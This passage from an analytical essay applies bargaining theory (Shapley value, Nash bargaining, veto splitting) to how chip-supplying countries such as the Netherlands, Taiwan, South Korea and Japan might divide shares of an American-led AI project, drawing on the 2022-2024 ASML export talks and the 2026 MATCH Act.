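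Economists have found the same pattern in wage bargaining. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, study a firm that bargains with two groups of workers. The groups organise jointly if they are substitutes and separately if they are complements. If an airline can't fly without its pilots or without its mechanics, each group can ground every plane by itself, and a joint union would only turn two threats into one. Inderst and Wey (2003), in *Bargaining, Mergers, and Technology Choice in Bilaterally Oligopolistic Industries*, find that suppliers' incentive to merge also depends on whether their products are substitutes or complements. In their model, companies negotiate in pairs and end up dividing the profits according to the Shapley value.

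*Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal 2003) gives the exact condition under which merging pays under the Shapley value. Two members' complementarity is what they add together minus what each adds alone. They gain by merging if the presence of other members lowers their complementarity, and lose if it raises it. In the example, Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories earn nothing without the United States and the other holders, whether together or apart, so their complementarity is 0. With everyone else present, they add 100 together but neither adds anything without the other, so their complementarity rises to 100 and they lose by merging. For A and C, it is 0 without B and 100 − 100 − 100 = −100 with B, so they gain by merging.

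Whether a bloc gains by bargaining jointly depends partly on how much its members could do without everyone else. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, discusses an example in which two players can earn 1 each alone and 2.5 together. Facing a third player jointly raises their shares slightly, from about 1.22 each to 1.25. If they hide information from each other and can earn only 2 together, no more than they earn separately, joining forces lowers their shares from 1.135 each to 1.125. A bloc of chip countries with no AI project of its own would be closer to the second case.

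We also can't tell from engineering alone whether two inputs are complements in bargaining. Ide (2024), in *Revisiting the Impact of Upstream Mergers with Downstream Complements and Substitutes*, shows that products that make each other more attractive to shoppers can still be substitutes for the shop if either one draws in enough customers for the shop's other products. Ide also discusses the argument that people may buy an insurance plan that leaves out one important hospital but refuse a plan that leaves out two, even if the hospitals offer different treatments.

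A joint AI project might similarly cope without Japanese photoresist or without South Korean memory, but lack the engineers to replace both at once. Suppose the United States could earn 40 with neither country, 90 with one and 100 with both. Japan and South Korea would then get a combined 23.3 if they bargained separately and 30 if they bargained as a bloc.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that a person can do worse by bargaining as part of a group than alone. Economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox. *Losses Due to Merger* (Cave 1980) gives a simple case in which three people can share a dollar if they all agree on how to split it. If they bargain separately, each gets a third. If two of them form a syndicate, the syndicate gets half, so its two members get a quarter each.

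Cave proves the same result for any number of people if everyone must agree and they divide money by the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that maximises the product of the parties' gains. Every bloc then loses unless it includes everybody. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, also find that forming a bloc doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining, where nothing happens without everyone's consent, but that it can in other situations.

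Their explanation, as Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga report it, is that a group which bargains as one party replaces several "rights to talk" with one. In Vidal-Puga's model, a right to talk is a chance to make a proposal. If a bloc kept all its members' chances, the four chip countries would make four-fifths of the proposals and get 80, the same as if they bargained separately. Vidal-Puga (2012), the published version of the same paper, shows that the paradox disappears in all convex games when blocs keep their members' chances. A project with five indispensable members is a convex game.

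So the loss from merging depends a good deal on who drafts the agreement. If American officials write half of the proposals, as in the earlier example, four separate holders get only 50 between them. A bloc that wrote the other half would also get 50, so the four would lose nothing by merging. In an American-led project, the loss could be much smaller than 30.

A bloc can also lose because outsiders react to it. In one of Cave's examples, two of three players earn 2 each when they act separately. If they merged and the third player kept its move, they could coordinate and earn 6 between them. But the third player anticipates this and changes its move, and the pair earns nothing. The United States might react to a chip bloc by spending more on substitutes, which would leave the chip countries with less to bargain over.

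### Adding a veto

If merging vetoes lowers a side's share, splitting them raises it. Suppose A and B can earn 100 together and would get 50 each. B then gives a friend, C, the right to block any deal. Three parties must now agree, so each gets 33.3, and B and C together get 66.7, although C has added nothing but a veto. B's own share falls from 50 to 33.3, but B still comes out ahead if it charges C more than 16.7 for the veto.

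This is a serious objection to using the Shapley value in a treaty, because it would reward governments for creating obstacles. Defenders of the rule can answer that it gives nothing to a member who adds nothing, so the members should calculate C's share as if B had never handed over the veto. That works if C's veto exists only on paper and everyone agrees to ignore it. But if B has put the machine in a vault that only C can open, the others must deal with C or go without the machine, however C got the veto.

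If the Netherlands is one of five veto players, it gets 20 percent for its hold over EUV machines. If Germany is a sixth veto player, the two countries together get 33.3 percent for the same machines. The United States also has a hold over the machines through their light source, but it already has a veto, so it can't claim a further share for that.

Germany's veto is real in that ASML can't finish machines without Zeiss. A second licence at EU level would be much closer to C's veto. At present, national governments issue export licences under common EU rules. If an EU body also had to approve each shipment, and could in practice refuse when The Hague and Berlin had agreed, there would be seven veto players with 14.3 each. The European side would then claim 42.9 for the same machine. The Dutch government would need almost half of that to match its original 20.

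Such a veto adds little bargaining power if the new body always follows the Dutch government, and if it doesn't, the Dutch have given away control of their own exports. Still, a body whose consent is required can sometimes win concessions from outsiders. In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a region of Belgium, held up the EU's trade agreement with Canada. It gave way after winning a legal declaration on how to interpret the agreement and a promise that Belgium would ask the EU's highest court to review part of it. These concessions were real, but far short of an equal share of the gains from the agreement.

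Extra vetoes also make any agreement less likely. If each consent had an independent 5 percent chance of failing, a project with five veto players would go ahead 77 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for one with seven. Even with this risk, the Europeans would gain from adding vetoes, because their expected share would rise from 15.5 to 29.9, while every other member's would fall from 15.5 to 10. The United States could respond by requiring separate Senate approval, and others could add vetoes of their own, until the shares were roughly back where they began and the project was much harder to start.

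The founders could prevent this by allowing one claim for each input, so that everyone with power over EUV machines shared a single 20. Washington could then use the same argument against the four chip countries. If the Netherlands and Germany shouldn't get more for splitting control of one machine, it might ask why four governments should get 80 instead of 50 for splitting control of one supply chain. The best answer is that the four can act independently and make different things, whereas a mirror has no use in the project except inside ASML's machine. That distinction is reasonable, but memory is also useless to the project without a processor, so what counts as one input is partly a matter of negotiation.

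### When governments charge by the chip

The Shapley value assumes that the members always reach the best possible agreement and argue only about how to divide the gains. Governments that charge separately for export licences might do much worse. The French mathematician Augustin Cournot showed why in 1838 with the example of two companies, one controlling copper and the other zinc, the two metals in brass.

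Suppose four governments each set a charge on every AI accelerator, buyers need all four licences, and issuing licences costs nothing. If the charges add up to P, buyers take 100 − P accelerators. A government that expects the other three to charge 60 in total will sell 40 − p licences at a price of p, and earns most at p = 20. All four reason the same way:

| | Four separate charges | One joint charge |
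|---|---|---|
| Total charge per accelerator | 80 | 50 |
| Accelerators sold | 20 | 50 |
| Holders' revenue | 1,600 | 2,500 |
| Buyers' gain | 200 | 1,250 |

The buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. Both buyers and holders do better under the joint charge, because each government, acting alone, ignores the sales the others lose because of its charge. If one government cut its charge from 20 to 19, buyers would take one more accelerator. That government's revenue would fall from 400 to 399, while each of the others would earn another 20.

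Merging still lowers the holders' proportion of the gains, as it does under the Shapley value. They get 1,600 of 1,800 (89 percent) when they charge separately and 2,500 of 3,750 (67 percent) when they charge jointly. They are better off charging jointly because the total more than doubles.

Each government would also still be tempted to stay out. If only two of the four formed a bloc, their combined revenue would fall from 800 to 625, and if three did, theirs would fall from 1,200 to 1,111. Only a bloc of all four would raise its members' revenue, and even then a member earning 625 could leave and earn 1,111 alone.

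Fixed payments would suit the four holders better than any charge per chip. If licences were free, buyers would buy 100 accelerators and gain 5,000. Four holders who each bargained separately with one buyer over a fixed payment would together get 80 percent of that gain, or 4,000, while a bloc would get half, or 2,500. So Cournot's example is a good reason to coordinate charges like the American 15 percent on Nvidia's H20 sales, but it gives little reason to negotiate a treaty with fixed shares through a single delegation.

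### What a bloc could do that the formula leaves out

Washington can pressure allies one at a time, and a bloc might resist better. Suppose the United States could impose a loss of D on each holder if the talks failed, at no cost to itself. The Shapley value would then give the four separate holders 80 − 0.8D between them. A bloc completely safe from such threats would get 50, which is better only if D is more than 37.5 per country, almost twice the share each hoped to win. Governments that fear for their military protection might well put the possible loss that high.

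Countries could also help each other withstand a failed negotiation. Chae and Heidhues show in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining* that two players on the same side of two independent markets, such as cable companies negotiating with broadcasters in different cities, can gain bargaining power by joining. The chip countries could try something similar by promising to compensate any member that lost trade after refusing an American demand. They could do this without giving up their separate vetoes.

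The most promising form of cooperation may be a narrow agreement on export licences. If South Korea refused to supply a project with memory, the project could turn to Micron, but Micron makes most of its memory chips in Taiwan and Japan. If those two governments agreed to block Micron's exports to any such project, South Korean memory would become almost indispensable, at least until Micron's American factories reached full output.

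In the earlier example where the project is worth 60 without South Korean memory, South Korea gets 8 and the other four countries get 23 each. With the agreement, all five get 20. South Korea gains 12 while Taiwan and Japan lose 3 each, so South Korea could compensate them and still keep half of its gain. The United States and the Netherlands also lose 3 each, without compensation. The three countries gain as a group because the agreement prevents the project from using a substitute for South Korean memory, while they still count as three separate parties when the shares are divided.

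### A project of their own

The chip countries would have a stronger reason to unite if they could build advanced AI without the United States. If nobody has a fallback, the four get a total of 80 out of the joint project's 100 by bargaining separately. A bloc with its own project worth f would get f plus half of the remainder, or 50 + f/2. That is more than 80 only if f is above 60, or three-fifths of the joint project's value.

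If the United States can also run a project alone, the bloc's own project doesn't have to be worth as much for the four countries to gain by bargaining together. With an American fallback of 60, the four get 32 in total if they bargain separately, and 20 if they bargain as a bloc with no project of its own. A bloc with its own project worth f would get 20 + f/2, which is more than 32 if f is more than 24.

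Better still, the four could own a project together and keep their separate vetoes over any wider deal. If their project were worth 60 and the United States had no fallback, they would keep the 60 and get four-fifths of the other 40, or 92 in total. Ray and Vohra's (2025) theory would give them less, because it treats a group's fallback as a minimum that any deal must give the group and doesn't subtract it before dividing the rest. A project worth 60 would then add nothing for the four countries, which already expected 80.

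The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues is the most detailed plan for such a project. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published it, and its 29 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is addressed to "AI bridge powers", meaning countries with substantial AI capabilities but too little scale to stay at the frontier alone.

Members would pool computers, researchers and data, and train shared models at a few main sites. Governments would oversee appointed managers, who could make decisions quickly. Each member's access to the results could depend on how much it contributed in money, computers, data or staff. Companies in each country would then build their own products on the shared models. This division of labour makes sense because a model costs the same to train however many countries use it.

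Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left long ago and may not want to return. The shortage of computing power is a larger problem. The blueprint counts the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, an older Nvidia accelerator, in the United States in October 2025, against 79,000 in the rest of the G7. It relies partly on five European "gigafactories", data centers with at least 100,000 AI chips each, opening by 2027. But according to Brookings, the European Commission did not invite bids for them until July 30, 2026.

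The blueprint projects that a leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028. At Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, that would buy less than half a gigawatt. Five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. The blueprint argues that a project can save money by choosing better research ideas, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, but it also warns that the bridge powers would have to invest much more to keep up. Brookings thinks that even a narrower effort, focused on robotics and industry, would need several hundred billion dollars, but the most likely European and national sources could provide tens of billions.

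According to the blueprint's notes, sufficient computing power means, in practice, American-produced processors. This is the blueprint's greatest weakness as a fallback, because it would have to work after talks with the United States had failed, when Washington would have the most reason to restrict those processors. Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, so a project that included Taiwan could threaten American supplies in return. It would still need its own processor designs. South Korean and Japanese companies design AI processors, but they depend on American design software.

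According to Brookings, Washington might respond even to a cautious project by attaching conditions to processor licences or using security ties to discourage countries from joining. Brookings describes a draft letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, in which the State Department tells governments they can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

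Even a second-rate project would give the chip countries some protection against losing access to American models. In June 2026 an American order barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and the company suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A country with its own model could have kept using it. But cheap Chinese models whose weights anyone can download offer some of the same protection, which reduces what the chip countries would gain by building their own.

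A bloc that wanted its own AI project as a fallback would need to buy and receive most of its processors before it started bargaining with the United States. Japan's Noetra, a publicly backed project to build AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. Once installed, they would keep running even if Washington stopped further sales.

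## Can a chokepoint holder credibly threaten to withhold its input?

The Netherlands would struggle to credibly threaten to withhold EUV machines from an American-led AI project. If it could refuse without being harmed, it might claim 20 out of 100 in a two-party deal with the United States. If refusing brought retaliation, its share could fall to 7.5 or even below zero.

The Netherlands would not pose much of a threat by staying out of the project. TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron already have ASML's machines, and the project could buy chips from them like any other customer. To prevent that, the Dutch government would have to refuse licences for exports to those companies, which use the same machines to make chips for phones and laptops. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that ASML expects about 20 percent of its sales this year to come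 from China, which leaves about 80 percent from customers that such a refusal would hit or alarm.

### How retaliation changes the share

Suppose that the United States and the Netherlands can earn 100 together, and that without a deal the United States would earn 60 and the Netherlands nothing. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of what each party gains over its fallback. If the Netherlands receives x, that product is

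(x − 0) × (100 − x − 60)

This is largest when x is 20, so the Netherlands gets 20 and the United States gets 80. Whenever the parties can freely divide the surplus, meaning the value that only an agreement can produce, each gets its fallback plus half the surplus. Here the surplus is 40, so each gets 20 more than its fallback. With two parties, the Shapley value gives the same result.

Now suppose that a Dutch refusal would start a dispute. The United States would retaliate with tariffs or export controls that cost the Netherlands 30. The dispute would also cost the United States 5, because American companies would lose some sales and supplies. The Dutch fallback is then −30 and the American one is 60 − 5 = 55. Without a deal the two would have 25 between them, so an agreement adds 75 and each side gets half of that:

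Netherlands: −30 + 37.5 = 7.5

United States: 55 + 37.5 = 92.5

The Dutch share is 20 plus half the difference between the American cost and the Dutch cost:

| Cost of a dispute to the Netherlands | Cost to the United States | Dutch share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 30 | 5 | 7.5 | 92.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| 45 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| 55 | 5 | −5 | 105 |

Even a dispute in which each side lost 30 would not change the shares. In the last row, the Netherlands would allow the exports and also give up something worth 5, such as some of its trade with China, to avoid the dispute.

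No retaliation takes place in any of these cases. The Dutch share falls because both governments foresee what would follow a refusal. If the Dutch thought there was only an even chance of retaliation, the expected costs would be 15 and 2.5, and the Netherlands would get 13.75.

The Dutch might have good reason to doubt that the United States would retaliate. Once the Netherlands had refused, the United States would lose another 5 by retaliating and gain nothing unless the Dutch then gave way. But the United States deals with dozens of allies, and if it let one refuse without consequences, others might try the same. The Netherlands has fewer such disputes, so it would benefit less from a reputation for toughness.

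### The US-Dutch talks of 2022 to 2024

Washington and The Hague have already bargained over ASML's exports, though over sales to China, not shares in an AI project. The talks concerned immersion machines, the most capable kind of deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machine. Dylan interviewed senior former officials from both governments who took part, and coded their answers to questions such as whether the Netherlands would have acted as early without American pressure. The study defines leverage as the ability to change or limit a leading power's decisions. Dylan chose ASML because it is about as strong a chokepoint as a middle-sized country can have, so if the Dutch had little leverage, other countries could hardly expect to have more.

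| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts its own exports of 11 types of chipmaking equipment and urges allies to adopt similar controls |
| January 2023 | President Biden raises the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the governments reach an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for ASML's three most advanced immersion models |
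| September 2023 | The Netherlands grants licences that let ASML continue shipments to China through January 2024 |
| October 2023 | The United States claims control over exports of less advanced models for use in advanced chipmaking |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences for some of the advanced models |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands adopts its own controls on the less advanced models, and the American ones cease to apply to them |
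| December 2024 | The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to control re-exports of ASML machines from third countries |

American export controls normally cover a foreign product only if American parts make up more than a set fraction of its value, often 25 percent. In October 2023 the United States lowered that threshold to zero for the less advanced machines, so any American part was enough. The foreign direct product rule can cover even machines with no American parts.

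The Dutch seem to have gained something from the talks. They had complained that American etching and deposition machines were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV. In October 2022 the United States restricted those machines first, at a cost to its own companies, especially Lam Research. Alan Estevez, the American official in charge of export controls, publicly called this a "down payment".

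ASML also gained time to sell to China. China bought 14 percent of ASML's output by value in 2022 and 29 percent in 2023, and China's share of immersion sales rose from 26 to 45 percent. Reports suggest that 21 DUV machines went to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. Even the American claim of control that October was useful to the Dutch government, which could tell Beijing that Washington had forced it to act.

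Dylan argues that little of this was leverage. The United States adopted the October 2022 controls because it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking, and would not have done so merely to please the Dutch. The two governments had agreed the timetable for the Dutch controls in January 2023, so the wait until June was not a Dutch victory. When the Americans learned how many machines ASML was shipping under the September licences, they complained, and the Dutch revoked some of those licences.

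ASML and the Dutch government did not always work together either. They sometimes joined the same calls with the Americans, and officials from both countries thought this closeness helped the Dutch. But the size of ASML's sales to China surprised the Dutch government, and one American official recalled that ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, blamed that government when Washington objected.

The strongest evidence against Dutch leverage is that none of the former American officials named Dutch retaliation as a reason to delay applying the foreign direct product rule to ASML. The United States could have applied the rule, which one former official called a "pistol on the table", from the start. It held back mainly because of the Biden administration's commitment to its alliances, though some officials also worried that allies would redesign their products without American parts. Several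 of the former officials wished they had moved faster.

The Netherlands, then, had an ally that preferred persuasion, which is useful but depends on who governs in Washington.

Dylan concludes that a middle-sized country needs three things to exercise leverage. It must control an input that the leading power can't easily replace. Losing that input must hurt the leading power more than withholding it hurts the country. And the country must be able to withstand escalation, at least for as long as the dispute matters. The leading power might escalate within the chip industry, for instance by cutting off American parts, or through finance or defence.

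Nash bargaining gives the Netherlands a larger share than this list suggests. It still gets 7.5 when it loses six times as much from a dispute as the United States does. But the calculation assumes that the two sides would divide the gains. If American officials never seriously imagine a refusal, they may see no reason to offer the Dutch a share, and it might be closer to zero.

China's experience with rare earths suggests that a threat to withhold an input can work when the holder meets all three conditions. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, and in October 2025 it announced broad new controls on their export. President Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff in response. By the end of the month the two countries had reached a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended one of its export rules.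 China could absorb American retaliation in a way that the Netherlands couldn't.

Dylan's evidence covers only one negotiation, and the interviews are a preview of a longer paper. Former officials may also remember their motives as nobler than they were, since it is easier to say they valued their allies than to admit they feared the Dutch. More importantly, the Dutch wanted permission to keep selling to China, not a share of an American project, and American officials had little reason to worry about a threat to withhold EUV machines if nobody had made one. The study is good evidence that owning a chokepoint doesn't frighten Washington by itself, but much weaker evidence about how Washington would respond to an explicit refusal.

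### The MATCH Act

Congress may soon take away much of the discretion that protected the Dutch under Biden. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment.

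ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, so the bill threatens its DUV sales and the servicing of more than 300 systems already there. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban on servicing could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). On 2025 sales, that would mean about €4.7 billion a year in lost revenue. Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026) reports that the investment bank JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent in expectation of the law. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives the highest figure, up to $9 billion in sales at risk.

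The direct cost to the United States would be much lower. American toolmakers already face restrictions in China, so the bill would mostly take sales away from their foreign competitors. This roughly matches the second row of the table, where retaliation hurts the Netherlands far more than the country that imposes it.

The Dutch government first tried to win goodwill, but Congress did not drop the bill. In June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the declaration to join Pax Silica, the US-led chip alliance, while in Washington to lobby against the bill (Gore-Langton 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). Darroch writes that the government hoped to show Congress that it was a reliable partner and that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary.

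The Dutch became blunter in November. The foreign ministry called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners", and Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands would "not be dictated to". In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, arguing that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026) reports that the cabinet then decided to send its own letter.

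In their reported remarks, Dutch ministers appealed to sovereignty and shared interests but did not threaten to withhold EUV machines from American or allied chipmakers.

They did look to the rest of Europe for support. Sjoerdsma said the cabinet was working closely with Brussels and preparing for the bill to pass. He felt backed by large EU countries and the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act* (2026). 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML：反对域外管控* (2026), which relays a report from the Taiwanese trade publication Digitimes, mentions Dutch calls for protective measures at the European level but gives no details.

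Since 2023, the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law, has allowed it to answer economic pressure with tariffs, limits on services or exclusion from public contracts. The European Commission has about four months to investigate, and member states then have about two months to decide whether coercion took place. Countermeasures might therefore come only after the MATCH Act's 150 days had run out, unless the EU began early.

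The bill had not become law by December 7, 2026. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for a group of chip bills on December 3. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the group included the MATCH Act, that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and that Scott's was the last approval needed. Darroch expected a vote later in December.

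The final text may be milder. According to Faisal, negotiators replaced the ban on servicing with a requirement for American permission. This would spare ASML an immediate loss, but it could make the Netherlands more dependent on the United States. American officials could grant or withhold permission to service ASML's machines in China depending on how the Dutch behaved on other matters, including a joint AI project.

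*New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners 2026) notes that the White House would have some discretion over how strictly to apply the law. President Trump might go easy on ASML to keep good relations with China, but a later president might not. The bill looked unlikely to pass until new revelations that Nvidia chips were being smuggled to China strengthened its supporters, so the Dutch position weakened because of a scandal at an American company in which ASML had no part.

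Complying also carries risks for the Netherlands. Reiners thinks that if ASML stopped servicing Chinese machines, China would probably make an example of the Netherlands to discourage other countries from siding with Washington. Suppose China would impose a loss of 10 on the Netherlands for joining the project, reducing the total value of an agreement from 100 to 90. Under Nash bargaining, the two partners would split the loss equally, so the United States would pay the Netherlands 5 in compensation and the Dutch net share would fall from 7.5 to 2.5. The MATCH Act, as described in these reports, offers no such compensation.

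### Threats across several relationships

The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger explain in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2023) that a dominant country can demand so much from others because it combines threats across largely unrelated relationships. A company or government that refuses one demand could lose trade, finance and technology at once.

Suppose the United States makes a demand that would harm the Netherlands by 12 units. Losing some American technology would harm it by 8, and losing access to some American banks would harm it by 7. Neither threat would work alone, because complying would do more harm than the punishment. Together the punishments would do 15 units of harm, so the Netherlands would comply. By combining the threats, the United States gains power without improving its position in either technology or banking.

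The Netherlands has one very strong relationship it could threaten to break off, and few others that matter as much. If the United States lost 5 from a Dutch refusal to supply EUV machines, and the EU could add 20 by restricting American technology companies in Europe, the total American loss would be 25. The Dutch share would then rise from 7.5 to 17.5. But other EU members would have to risk their own trade to do this, and they might want part of the extra 10.

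*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) finds that a country's power rises disproportionately as it nears control of an input's entire supply. Raising its market share from 90 to 100 percent therefore adds much more power than raising it from 50 to 60. A modest alternative supplier can remove much of that power, and the paper estimates that countries could protect themselves substantially without breaking up world trade.

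This applies to both sides of the dispute over ASML. A second maker of EUV machines would sharply reduce Dutch power, even if it supplied only a tenth of the market. A second source of EUV light outside the United States would also sharply reduce American power over ASML, which is what worried the former officials who feared that allies would design out American parts.

### Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

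Taiwan could do far more damage than the Netherlands in a short time, because new accelerators would soon stop arriving if it withheld its chips. But the United States is Taiwan's main source of weapons and its only plausible protector against a Chinese invasion, and no treaty requires the United States to defend the island. Suppose the United States would lose 40 in a dispute and Taiwan would lose 70. In a two-party deal with an American fallback of 60, Taiwan would get 5. If Taiwan's loss were 100 instead, it would get −10. A Taiwanese government might well decide that losing American protection would be worse than giving up anything it could earn from an AI project.

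Some people in Taiwan believe the island's chip industry is a "silicon shield", because the United States needs it too much to let China capture or destroy it. If they are right, withholding chips from the United States would weaken one of the main reasons for America to defend Taiwan. It would also strengthen the case for moving production to Arizona.

Taiwan has been bolder with weaker countries. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office there. It suspended the restrictions two days later to allow talks. The threat was believable because South Africa had little ability to retaliate. But the episode was too short to show how far Taiwan would have gone.

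Taiwan can still refuse American demands without threatening to cut off supplies. Its government called the American goal for moving chip production impossible and kept negotiating. If Taiwan can slow a project just by being unhelpful, it may gain more that way than by making an open threat, because the United States would find it hard to justify abandoning an ally over a delayed factory.

South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States and hosts about 28,500 American troops. That makes it safer than Taiwan, but it borders North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Washington can also hurt South Korea through the memory industry, because Samsung and SK Hynix both run large factories in China that need American tools. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would end their standing permission to import such equipment, and it later gave them annual approvals instead. South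 Korea could stop the supply of HBM within weeks, but it could expect trouble at those factories soon afterwards.

Japan also relies on American protection, but the United States depends on Japan too. It has more troops there than in any other foreign country and would need its bases there in a war over Taiwan. Japan could also make smaller threats than the Netherlands. It could slow exports of a single chemical or type of wafer and wait for a response. A smaller threat is more credible because Japan would lose less by carrying it out, but it also puts less pressure on the other side.

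Japan has been careful even about hinting at such a threat. In May 2025 its finance minister, Katsunobu Kato, said Japan's holdings of American government bonds, which exceed $1 trillion, could be used as leverage in trade talks. Two days later he said Japan wasn't considering a threat to sell them. A large sale would have lowered the value of the bonds Japan still held, much as an EUV embargo would damage ASML. The proposed MATCH Act also covers Japan's Tokyo Electron.

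### What a threat costs later

Even a successful threat encourages customers to look for other suppliers. In the earlier estimates, a holder whose input would take ten years to replace could claim 30.7 percent of a project from a single partner. If the first threat prompted research that cut this time to five years, the holder could claim 19 percent in the next negotiation. The holder could avoid this loss by obtaining a permanent share before the substitute appeared, but a temporary concession might be worth less than the bargaining power it gave up.

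Japan's 2019 controls on exports to South Korea show how uneven the response can be. Besides photoresist, the controls covered hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers, and a plastic film used in displays. They followed rulings by South Korea's highest court that Japanese companies must compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan said the controls were for national security.

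South Korea responded by supporting domestic suppliers, and its chipmakers became more willing to test those suppliers' products. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, presents the episode as a case of coercion leading the target to build its own industry. South Korean trade figures support this for hydrogen fluoride. Imports from Japan fell 88 percent, from about $67 million in 2018 to about $8 million in 2022.

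They support it much less for photoresist. Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell from about 93 percent to 77 percent over the same four years, but the Japanese-owned joint venture in Belgium supplied some of the difference, so Japanese companies kept part of the business. South Korea might have replaced more if Japan had stopped granting licences, because chipmakers had little reason to risk lower yields while the familiar product was still arriving.

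It is also debatable whether the controls achieved anything for Japan. In March 2023 the South Korean government proposed to compensate the forced labourers through a South Korean foundation, which was much closer to what Japan wanted, and Japan lifted the controls that month. But South Korea had elected a new president who wanted better relations with Japan, which seems a more likely explanation for the proposal than a shortage of chemicals, since South Korean factories had never stopped. By then Japanese producers had lost most of their South Korean market for hydrogen fluoride.

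China is a longer test case, because it has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019. Its chipmakers first got more out of their older DUV machines, and by 2023 Huawei was selling phones with 7-nanometre-generation processors made in China without EUV. They also bought far more machines than they needed at the time. According to IO+, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of ASML's DUV machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would therefore have a delayed effect, while yields would fall within 12 to 18 months at factories that lost ASML's maintenance. Other customers threatened with a cutoff would probably stockpile too if they had any warning.

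In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The Chinese government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

A year earlier, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said that the lack of EUV would leave China's chip industry 10 to 15 years behind the West. ASML's history also suggests a longer wait. It shipped its first full demonstration machines in 2006, but chipmakers began volume production with EUV only in 2018. If China took as long to go from its 2025 prototype to volume production, it would get there in about 2037. It could go faster because it knows the method works, or slower because it can't buy Zeiss's mirrors.

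If China makes working chips by 2028 or 2030, that will be 9 to 11 years after the ban began. This is close to the earlier estimate that an ally would need at least ten years to replace ASML, although an ally could buy German optics and would face no export controls. But a machine that can make some chips isn't necessarily one that a factory can run day and night at a reasonable cost.

ASML now cites China's progress as an argument against the MATCH Act. Dassen has said that limiting sales would make Chinese competitors develop their own tools faster. ASML has an interest in saying this because it earns billions of euros from sales to China, and China was trying to build its own lithography machines long before 2019. Still, Chinese factories have much more reason to accept an inferior domestic machine when they can't be sure of getting ASML's. An American-led project that had once faced a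 Dutch embargo would have the same incentive to find an alternative, and much more money to spend on xLight, Substrate or another competitor.

### If advanced AI seemed close

Governments might accept much higher costs if they believed advanced AI was near. Suppose the project were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the United States could earn 600 alone, and a dispute would still cost the Netherlands 30 and the United States 5. The Netherlands would then get 187.5, almost 19 percent of the total, compared with 7.5 percent before. Retaliation that seems frightening in a trade dispute would be small compared with the project's value.

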